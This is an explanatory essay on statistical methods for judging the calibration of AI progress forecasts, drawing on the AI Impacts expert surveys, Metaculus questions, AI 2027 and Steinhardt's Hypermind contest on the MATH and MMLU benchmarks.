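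If four outcomes land at the 60th, 80th, 97th and 98th percentiles, their upper-tail probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.03 and 0.02, and *X* is 19.9. A calibrated forecaster would get a value at least that high 1.1% of the time, which is close to the 1.4% from counting misses. But if the last outcome had been at the 99.99th percentile, the 1.1% would fall to 0.02%, while the count would still be two misses out of four.

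The test is more sensitive, but its result depends heavily on the exact shape of the far tail of the forecaster's distribution, which may reflect a platform's drawing tool more than her beliefs. If the record shows only that two outcomes were above the 95th percentile, the cautious choice is to enter 0.05 for each, which gives 3.0%.

The next table shows the results of all the tests for four invented forecasters from the first section, who each answered ten questions. Each percentage is the chance that a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly, and † marks a rejection at the 5% level.

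| Forecaster | Outcomes outside 90% intervals | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Same test, folded | Anderson-Darling | Fisher, upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 (65%) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45% |
| Biased (too low) | 3 (7%) | 0.47† | 0.26 | 5.75† | 0.2%† |
| Overconfident | 6 (0.01%)† | 0.31 | 0.58† | 3.33† | 3.8%† |
| Needlessly wide | 0 (100%) | 0.33 | 0.64† | 1.86 | 80% |

Six of the overconfident forecaster's ten outcomes fall outside her 90% intervals, but she passes the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because the misses on the two sides balance. She fails Fisher's test for the upper tail, which could lead an analyst to conclude that she forecasts too low. Yet the same test on her lower tail gives a p-value of 5.2%, almost as strong a sign that she forecasts too high. Fisher's method is sensitive to extreme outcomes on the side being tested and depends little on outcomes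 on the other side, so it's worth running in both directions before diagnosing bias.

A list of percentiles may pass every test even if the forecasts contain biases that cancel out. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no departure from uniformity in the pooled percentiles of an AI forecasting tournament, although forecasts for some categories of question were biased in opposite directions.

### Deciding when to test

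All these probabilities assume that the analyst fixed the number of questions in advance. In practice, people often check a forecaster's record because something surprising has just happened. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who plans to test after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she tests then, an ordinary test is invalid because the outcomes determined the sample size.

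If a calibrated forecaster answers 40 unrelated questions, a critic who looks for any four consecutive questions with at least two upper tail misses has about a 22% chance of finding them. For four questions chosen in advance, the chance of at least two such misses is 1.4%.

Some tests stay valid however often the analyst checks the data, but they don't help when someone singled out the forecast record after the outcome was known.

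### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster's true rate of upper tail misses is 10%, twice what it should be. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster. The standard approximation for the number of independent questions she needs is

*n ≈ [1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 149*

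where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The exact number is slightly higher, because misses come in whole numbers. With 150 questions, she would have to see at least 13 misses to reject, and a forecaster with a 10% miss rate would have that many only about three times in four.

Larger faults are easier to find. If the true rate of upper tail misses is 20%, 27 questions are enough. But with four questions, a forecaster with that rate would have two or more such misses just 18% of the time, so her record would usually look fine. A short record that passes a test is therefore very weak evidence of calibration, though one that fails can be fairly strong evidence against it.

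Valentin shows the same problem with a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated by construction. With ten outcomes, the share that falls within her intervals varies so much that she can look overconfident or far too cautious. Researchers at Metaculus ran a similar check on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The site's community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the researchers' simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

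Very long records have the opposite problem. No forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so a test with thousands of outcomes will reject almost anyone, however trivial the fault. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a paper on forecast-scoring software, warns that the Anderson-Darling test is too strict in practice. Valentin's remedy is to set a tolerance in advance, usually between 1 and 5 percentage points of coverage, and reject only forecasters who fall short by more than that. Records of AI forecasts are usually too short for this to matter.

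### Questions that share causes

The figure of 150 holds only if the questions are independent, and AI questions usually aren't. One new model can raise the best score on a dozen benchmarks in a week. If a forecaster didn't expect it, her forecasts will be too low on all of them, and the analyst will count one mistake 12 times.

If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r*, the average over *n* questions varies as much as an average over

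*n / (1 + (n − 1) r)*

independent questions. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 20 / 6.7, or about 3. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the formula never rises above 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. An analyst who needs 150 independent questions can't get there with any number of related ones unless their average correlation is below 0.007.

The relevant *r* is the correlation between the values the analyst is averaging. Tail misses are rare, so they are less correlated than the percentiles. If the percentiles, converted to positions on a bell curve, have a correlation of 0.3, then upper tail misses have a correlation of about 0.1. When the analyst counts those misses, the 20 questions are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, rather than the 3 that a correlation of 0.3 would imply.

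Correlation also changes what a cluster of misses can prove. The next table returns to the calibrated forecaster with four questions.

| Upper tail misses out of four | Independent questions | Correlation of 0.3 on the bell curve | All four outcomes move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18.5% | 16% | 5% |
| At least two | 1.4% | 3.1% | 5% |
| At least three | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.3 roughly doubles the chance of two or more misses but multiplies the chance of three or more by ten. Wrongly assuming that misses are independent is therefore most misleading for the records with the most misses.

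A forecaster can have correlated percentiles without having done anything wrong. If she forecasts four years ahead every January, successive forecasts share three years, so a breakthrough in those years affects several outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts have dependent percentiles when they overlap like this, and that complex dependence often hinders formal tests.

A dozen outcomes are too few to estimate *r* reliably. The analyst can instead repeat her calculation with several plausible values of *r*, or group questions that have an obvious common cause and count each group once. Her conclusion is weak if it holds only when *r* is zero.

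In the extreme case, many forecasters answer one question. Suppose 1,000 people forecast the best score on the same benchmark, and the result lands above the 95th percentile for 900 of them. If their distributions are alike, the misses have a correlation of nearly 1, and the formula gives about one independent observation. The 900 misses show how widely people shared the mistake, but to learn how often such mistakes happen, the analyst needs more questions rather than more forecasters.

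### Why coverage isn't enough

If an analyst counts only hits, a forecaster does best by making her intervals as wide as possible. If the analyst also penalizes her for catching too many outcomes, she can still game the test by giving an interval that covers everything on nine questions out of ten and one that can't possibly be right on the tenth. Her 90% intervals then contain exactly 90% of the outcomes but give the reader no useful information. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) recommends using proper scoring rules to assess sharpness as well.

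Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that some intuitively appealing scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but reporting 100% earns 0.7, so she does better by exaggerating.

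The pinball score (also called the quantile score) is a proper rule for a single percentile. If the forecaster gives *q* as the value at level *τ*, her penalty is

*τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it isn't*

When a forecaster states a 95th percentile, *q*, her penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the outcome exceeds *q* and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. If she raises *q* by one point, her expected penalty rises by 0.05 times the probability that the outcome is below *q* and falls by 0.95 times the probability that it is above. The rise and fall balance only when the outcome has a 95% chance of being below *q*, so she does best by stating the percentile she actually believes. She can't improve her expected score by setting *q* absurdly high, as she could when scored on coverage.

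The CRPS, which the previous section used in a threshold-weighted version, extends this to the whole distribution. It is the average of twice the pinball penalty over all levels from 0 to 1, which equals

*CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx*

where *1[x ≥ y]* is 1 if *x* is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster gives a single number instead of a distribution, it reduces to the distance between that number and the outcome.

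The log score, written as a penalty, is *−ln f(y)*, where *f* is the forecaster's probability density and *y* is the outcome. The probabilities she gave to nearby values don't affect the score.

### How each score treats a far tail miss

The differences become large when an outcome lands far in the tail. Suppose two forecasters predict a benchmark score with bell curves centred on 20, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the other with 10. The next table shows their penalties for three possible outcomes, with the penalty for the narrower forecast first in each pair.

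| Outcome | Pinball, 95th percentile | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 2.3 | 2.5 and 3.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 and 0.3 | 7.3 and 6.0 | 4.5 and 3.7 |
| 50 | 20.7 and 12.9 | 27.2 and 24.4 | 20.5 and 7.7 |

An outcome of 50 is an upper tail miss for both forecasters. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecaster does only 12% worse, because both expected a score of about 20 and were about 30 points off. Under the log score, she does far worse, because she gave the outcome a density about 365,000 times lower than the other forecaster did. Each point beyond 50 adds about 1 to the CRPS, while the log penalty for a bell curve grows with the square of the distance from its center.

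The choice of score affects how many good results a forecaster needs to make up for a bad miss. When the outcome is exactly 20, the narrow forecaster beats the wide one under both scores. Making up for the outcome of 50 would take three such results under the CRPS and 19 under the log score.

The Metaculus researchers described this pattern in their own AI questions. The site's "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then makes the combined forecast more confident. On questions with a numerical answer, it scored about the same as the community forecast under the CRPS but worse under the log score. The researchers attributed this mainly to overconfidence. Their version of the CRPS rescales each question's range so that the penalty can't exceed 1, whereas the log penalty has no upper limit. On the questions with the worst scores, the community forecast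 was already overconfident, and the adjustment made it more so. The extra confidence hardly changed a CRPS that was already bad, but it could make the log score much worse.

Bracher and colleagues found something similar when they compared 26 flu forecasting models. Two of the models had fairly accurate central estimates but tails that were too thin. They did comparatively well under the CRPS but exceptionally badly under the log score.

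The two scores can rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 and a 95th percentile of 118, and a sharper one has a mean of 80 and a 95th percentile of 128. The outcome is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score because its heavier tail gave 190 a higher probability. The second does better on a weighted average of pinball penalties because its percentiles were mostly closer to 190. If the forecasts were of hospital beds needed, the second would have led to better preparation, even though it gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Bracher and colleagues therefore think the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors, and that the log score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast could do serious harm.

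The log score reveals more than the pinball score about whether forecasters understood how uncertain AI progress was, but it has practical problems. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens receives an infinite penalty. Organisers of a US flu forecasting contest avoided this by capping the penalty at 10, but the capped score was no longer proper. The log score also can't be calculated from a handful of published percentiles without guessing the shape of the distribution between and beyond them. If the 95th is the highest published percentile, the guess matters most for outcomes above it. The pinball score can be calculated from the published percentiles alone, so it may be the only fair option for scoring such outcomes in old records.

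The CRPS and pinball score depend on units. If a record mixes test scores with revenue in millions of dollars, the revenue questions will mostly determine the overall score unless the analyst rescales them. Converting the values to logarithms can also change which forecaster scores best. With the log score, a change of units adds the same amount to every forecaster's penalty, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same.

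A score alone can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because questions differ in difficulty. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only for forecasters who answered the same questions. Someone who forecasts next month's results on an old benchmark may receive much lower penalties than someone who forecasts results on a new benchmark three years ahead, and still be worse calibrated.

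## Judging forecasts of when a milestone will arrive

A question about when AI will first reach a milestone resolves only when AI reaches it, whereas a question about the best benchmark score next June resolves on a fixed date. An analyst who checks a set of milestone questions after a few years will therefore have outcomes mostly for the milestones that came early. The others have no outcome percentile yet, and leaving them out can make a calibrated forecaster look badly biased.

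### Why the resolved questions look early

Suppose a calibrated forecaster predicts dates for 100 unrelated milestones and gives each a 20% chance of happening by today. About 20 will have happened, all in the earliest fifth of her forecast distributions. Every one of those came before her median, and about five came before her 5th percentile. If we count only the resolved questions, her rate of early tail misses is about 25% instead of 5%.

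If a calibrated forecaster gave a milestone a probability *G* (at least 5%) of arriving by today, and it did arrive, the chance that it came before her 5th percentile is 0.05/*G*. When less time has passed since her forecast, *G* is smaller, so the expected share of arrived milestones that came before her 5th percentile is larger, and her record looks like that of someone who underestimates AI progress on every milestone.

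The remedy is to ask something that already has an answer for every question, which is whether the milestone has happened yet. Each forecast distribution includes a probability for "by today", and the analyst can add these up:

*expected number reached = G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ*

She then compares the sum with the number of milestones reached. In the example, the sum is 100 × 0.2 = 20, which matches the number reached. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the sum of *G(1 − G)*, which is 4 here, so any count from about 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. Shared causes make the count more variable but don't change the expected number.

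This test uses only the part of each distribution before today, so it can't show whether a median of 2045 is sensible. The analyst should choose the date of the count in advance.

### Forty-one questions on Metaculus

In 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when something would happen in AI. He used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Seven of the questions had resolved, six of them early, and five of those six resolved before the community's 25th percentile. The other 34 had not resolved, and looking only at the seven that had would suggest that the community badly underestimated the pace of AI.

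Dillon also checked what probability the community had given each of the 41 questions of resolving by then. He had only the quartiles of each forecast, so he could place a question in a band but couldn't give its exact probability. The third column below adds up the lowest and highest probabilities that each band allows.

| Forecast chance of having resolved | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
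|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven resolutions is near the bottom of the possible range, so the community no longer appears to have underestimated how many milestones would arrive. If anything, it expected them too soon. The 30 questions in the lowest band are weak evidence either way, because their forecasts may have ranged from below 1% to above 20%. On the other 11 questions, the forecasts implied at least 5.75 resolutions, and there were four.

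A calibrated community would see four or fewer about 20% of the time if every probability was at the bottom of its band, and 3% of the time if every probability was in the middle. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which they probably weren't, so the true chances are likely to be higher.

The result also depends on a single disputed resolution. According to comments on Metaculus, one of the unresolved questions in the top band perhaps should have resolved. Counting it would raise the two chances to 43% and 12%. Someone who had written many of the site's AI questions told Dillon they planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but 18 months later this hadn't happened. Treating "unresolved" as "not reached" makes forecasters look too optimistic whenever a platform neglects its questions.

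Dillon called his evidence weak, and I think that's right. The data do rule out using the six early arrivals as proof that forecasters were too slow. (He saw no need for this correction on numerical and yes-or-no questions.)

### How the AI Impacts surveys turn three answers into a distribution

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked published AI researchers when they expected AI milestones to arrive. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

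In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a whole distribution. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and usually has a long right tail, to each person's three points. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, so the published curve is a linear pool.

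Among people asked in this way in 2023, the median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gave those three answers, a gamma curve with its median at 20 years fits closely, reaching 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three answers. The researchers choose the curve that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

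*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that curves fitted to survey answers can misstate the forecasts. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error penalises this gap no more than one between 50% and 60%, even though the curve cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. In the worst fits, the curve matched two of the three answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

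The fitted curves match people's answers least closely in the tails, which makes them awkward to use for finding tail misses. For individual respondents, using only the three points they stated would be safer. The fit matters less for the pooled result, which barely changed when Adamczewski tried flexible curves that pass through all three points.

The method of combining respondents' answers has a larger effect. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, gives a narrower distribution. Adamczewski prefers a curve that uses the median and also merges the HLMI question with a similar one about occupations. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, while the published HLMI curve reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. An arrival in the early 2030s would therefore be fairly early on the published curve but extremely early on his, and he has very little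 confidence that the median is the better choice.

Neither curve shows how much the respondents disagreed. On the merged question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Grace and colleagues also warn that the band around their 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

### How the wording changes the date

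Half of the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half are given years and asked for probabilities. If people had settled beliefs about the date, both versions would give the same results. In 2023, respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. In the pooled curves, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

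AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it assigns the versions at random and keeps each respondent on the same version throughout, so the two groups weren't different kinds of people. It still uses both versions and combines them in the headline results. I think that's reasonable for a summary, but the combined date averages two inconsistent answers, so an analyst who wants to score it should also calculate the outcome's percentile under each version.

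A second difference in wording has an even larger effect. Some respondents forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task (HLMI) should also be able to do every occupation. But in 2023 the pooled forecast put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation by 2116.

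Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Perhaps thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate makes full automation seem further off.

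The researchers also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation.

If machines that could do everything arrived in 2031, that date would fall at about the 20th percentile of the 2023 forecast for tasks, but below the 10th percentile (2037) of the forecast for occupations. The same researchers made both forecasts in the same month, yet the progress they predicted would look unremarkable or rather slow depending on which question the analyst chose.

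### Scoring the milestones that have come due

HLMI hasn't arrived, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, and some of those forecasts are old enough to check. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do by early 2023. Levermore judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had been reached.

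Since early and late milestones can cancel out in a total, Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the median forecasts and got 0.21. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so the experts weren't much better than that at telling which milestones would arrive. But the overall pace they expected was about right. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

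The score depends on difficult judgements. Shortly after publication, Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, one on playing StarCraft and one on AI systems explaining their own moves in games, and this worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. In the comments, a reader marked an essay by GPT-3.5 as "a 5 - maybe a 6", just short of the high mark the milestone required. Levermore thought GPT-4 would meet the standard but left it out because counting it would have gone against his criteria.

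Levermore also used the survey's reported probabilities instead of fitting a distribution for each milestone, which often meant rounding down. Full distributions would probably have given an expected number higher than nine. He thinks his count of ten was conservative too, so the match between the two numbers is less exact than it looks. Still, I see no sign in this record that researchers in 2016 greatly underestimated progress over the next six years.

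By 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, and earlier dates for three. These later forecasts don't show that the milestones themselves are late, because the survey keeps asking about tasks that AI may already have done.

### When the forecast date moves

The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier, slowly at first and then quickly, while the dates for individual tasks moved later. The results of the 2024 survey came out in September 2026, and the figures here are from an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

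| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found it too large to be explained by sampling error. Changes in who responds are harder to rule out. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, although respondents from the new venues held similar opinions. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

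Researchers have changed their minds since 2016, but that doesn't show that their 2016 forecast was wrong. Their 2016 date may turn out to be closer to the truth than their 2024 date, and nobody can calculate the outcome's percentile in either forecast until HLMI arrives.

A pattern of revisions can still be informative. A forecaster who uses her information well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will next revise her probability that something happens by a date such as 2040. Someone who keeps revising it upwards is probably reacting too slowly to new information. The HLMI date moved earlier three times in a row, but the first move was only a year and each survey had a different sample, so I treat this as a mild warning about the later dates.

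Median dates also move without any news. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year until it happens. Her median is about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without the milestone arriving, her median is still about 6.6 years away, so the calendar date has moved a year later. She made no mistake, and she had given this shift a 90% chance of happening.

Forecasts on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, the date for a less demanding milestone, "weakly general AI", moved later. Part of that later shift is what any forecaster should expect when a year passes without the milestone, though some people will see the whole shift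 as an admission that the earlier forecast was too optimistic. Waiting alone can't move a date earlier, so the shift from 2039 to 2031 needs another explanation, such as new evidence or new forecasters.

To check whether the 2025 forecasters were too optimistic, an analyst would look up the probability they gave to the milestone arriving by the end of 2026. If they gave it 20% and it doesn't arrive, the outcome will be one they considered 80% likely. Similarly, the 2023 survey's pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will hardly count against the respondents, who gave that outcome a 90% chance.

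### Why AI 2027 has no percentiles

In April 2025, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. The group later compared real events with the scenario and estimated that they were moving at about 65% of its pace. It has since raised that estimate to 75%. An event the scenario places 12 months after publication would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

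Progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, a useful counterexample to the idea that AI always beats the forecasts. But this result can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because a scenario is a single path with no forecast distribution around it. The result would be ordinary if their 90% interval ran from 40% to 150% of the scenario's pace, but a lower tail miss if it ran from 80% to 120%.

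The group did publish some probabilities alongside the story. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims by people in the field, quotes the group's forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The story puts this milestone in 2027, but the group's rough median in April 2025 was 2028. Its members therefore thought the milestone would more likely than not arrive later than in their story, so they should have expected a grade below 100%.

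Later in 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, published a trajectory from a newer model in which a similar milestone, an automated coder, arrives in May 2031. He set every input to its median, which doesn't generally produce the median arrival date, so May 2031 may not be the model's median forecast.

Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that the same collection evaluates, nine overestimated AI progress. One was a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another was that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, would reach 75% by the end of the year, when it reached only about 37%. Only one of the 12 included a numerical probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, which did not happen.

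All 12 predictions had deadlines, so early arrivals weren't overrepresented as they were on Metaculus. The selection happened earlier, when people decided what to predict in public. Researchers who expect little to happen in the next year seldom post about it, while people who make striking short-term predictions are, according to the collection, more likely to think AI is about to be impressive.

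### Short-term accuracy and distant dates

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet, but accuracy on near-term benchmarks might show whose HLMI dates to trust. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 allows a rough check. Its respondents' combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI (defined there as AI better than humans at every cognitive task) was 2030. From this, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes that the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, though it calls the inference naive.

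The same post reports that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on one-year questions as those who expected it later, so we can't use their forecasting scores to judge which long-term view is right. The two groups presumably disagree about what follows high benchmark scores, such as how quickly AI systems become able to do whole jobs.

Three of the group's own staff shared their names, and they finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where they expected faster progress than occurred. For one, the question was about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and for the other two it was about RE-Bench. They were good short-term forecasters who sometimes overestimated the pace of progress, and a bias that loses a few points on a one-year question could put a forecast of a distant date off by many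 years.

Levermore likewise cautioned that decent forecasts of narrow tasks in the 2016 survey didn't clearly imply good forecasts of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts necessarily have no track record on AGI itself.

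## The forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

The 12.7% forecast for MATH came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched with his research group on Hypermind in August 2021. The contest had fixed dates, so its first forecasts could be scored within a year. People mostly remember the first round, in which two of four results landed above the forecasters' 95th percentiles, but the later rounds are more mixed.

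### How the contest worked

Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system classifies small photographs altered slightly to fool it.

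Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among the four forecast dates, with more money for the later ones. There were 60 to 70 participants, so Steinhardt put the average payout at about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. Open Philanthropy funded the forecasts. The contest accepted entries until the end of September 2021, nine months before the first forecast date and almost four years before the last.

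The rules on which results counted were generous. A company could keep its model private if it reported the result in a paper or through an official channel. On MATH, systems could write out their working and train on anything except the test set. For MMLU, the Metaculus question *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which copied the Hypermind rules, excluded models trained specifically on the benchmark's data.

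By the standards of 2021, the forecasters were optimistic about MATH. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and their median forecasts for the four dates were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. The last forecast amazed Steinhardt. He wrote that his own range for 2025 might not have reached 50%, but he assumed the forecasters were right.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Difference in points | Position in the forecast |
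|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | inside |

Steinhardt's charts show the MATH and MMLU results in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The other two results were somewhat off-centre, but the forecasters had given values like those a reasonable probability.

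The miss on MMLU was smaller than the one on MATH, but a difference of 10 points was still enough to put the result in the tail because the forecast distribution was narrow. The miss didn't require a sudden breakthrough. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists a score of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher model by December 2021, about two months after entries closed. That was already above the median forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla then scored 67.5% in March 2022.

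Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than the median forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability. But this was a single result, and it fell within the forecast's 90% interval, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Google published Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. If the paper had come out a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, below the median forecast. The contest would then have had only one upper-tail miss in four questions, which is unremarkable.

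Even if Google had waited, the forecasters would still have greatly underestimated progress on MATH. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the result was 69.6%.

### How much two misses in four can prove

A calibrated forecaster has a 1.4% chance of two or more upper-tail misses on four independent questions, or 5.2% if misses on either side count. The second figure is fairer here because nobody announced in advance that only upper misses would count.

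Both figures assume independence, which is doubtful here. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, and bigger, better-trained models tend to do better on both. But separate teams set the two records, and Minerva's depended partly on extra training on mathematical and technical text. Counting the two as one question gives one miss in three. A calibrated forecaster would get at least one upper miss in three questions about 14% of the time, or at least one miss on either side about 27% of the time.

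Steinhardt's review left out the contest's two other questions, about how much computing power various countries and organisations would use. If neither produced a miss, the record becomes two upper misses in six questions, and the 1.4% rises to 3.3%.

So the count alone isn't strong evidence of poor calibration. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence against that one forecast, since the result was four times the median.

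### What other forecasters had expected

Steinhardt used two forecasts from people with strong track records to check whether Hypermind had attracted weak forecasters or paid them too little to try hard.

One was by Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest and posted his forecasts on his blog, and who later worked on AI 2027. The MATH result of 50.3% was far above his 95th percentile, and he called his forecast "quite poor". Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, but Lifland hadn't reached the limit on this question. He would probably have given high scores more weight with a more flexible tool, but he thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

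The limit mattered more on MMLU, where Lifland had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD [standard deviation] so low???" He estimated a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval. The software's limit may therefore partly explain the contest's second miss.

Lifland (2022) reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he placed 70th of 146, slightly above average. He did so despite two bad misses because the crowd also missed badly on those questions. (Steinhardt's figure of 60 to 70 participants is presumably per benchmark.) A ranking like this compares forecasters with each other, so it can't reveal an error that nearly all of them made.

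The other comparison came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt chose for its track record and its interest in AI. He paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and it used software that put no limits on the distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group thought there was only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

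The best score can't fall over time, so Samotsvety's probability that it would pass 50.3% by 2022 should have been no higher than its probability for 2026, which was about 25%. Steinhardt presumes it was much lower, which seems right, but the group never gave him a forecast for 2022, so we can't work out an exact percentile for that year.

The two comparisons are also not fully independent, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. But they show that better pay, better software and a good record elsewhere weren't enough to forecast MATH accurately.

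### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to register his own forecasts. In July 2022, he and his research group spent about an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making initial forecasts and revising them after a discussion.

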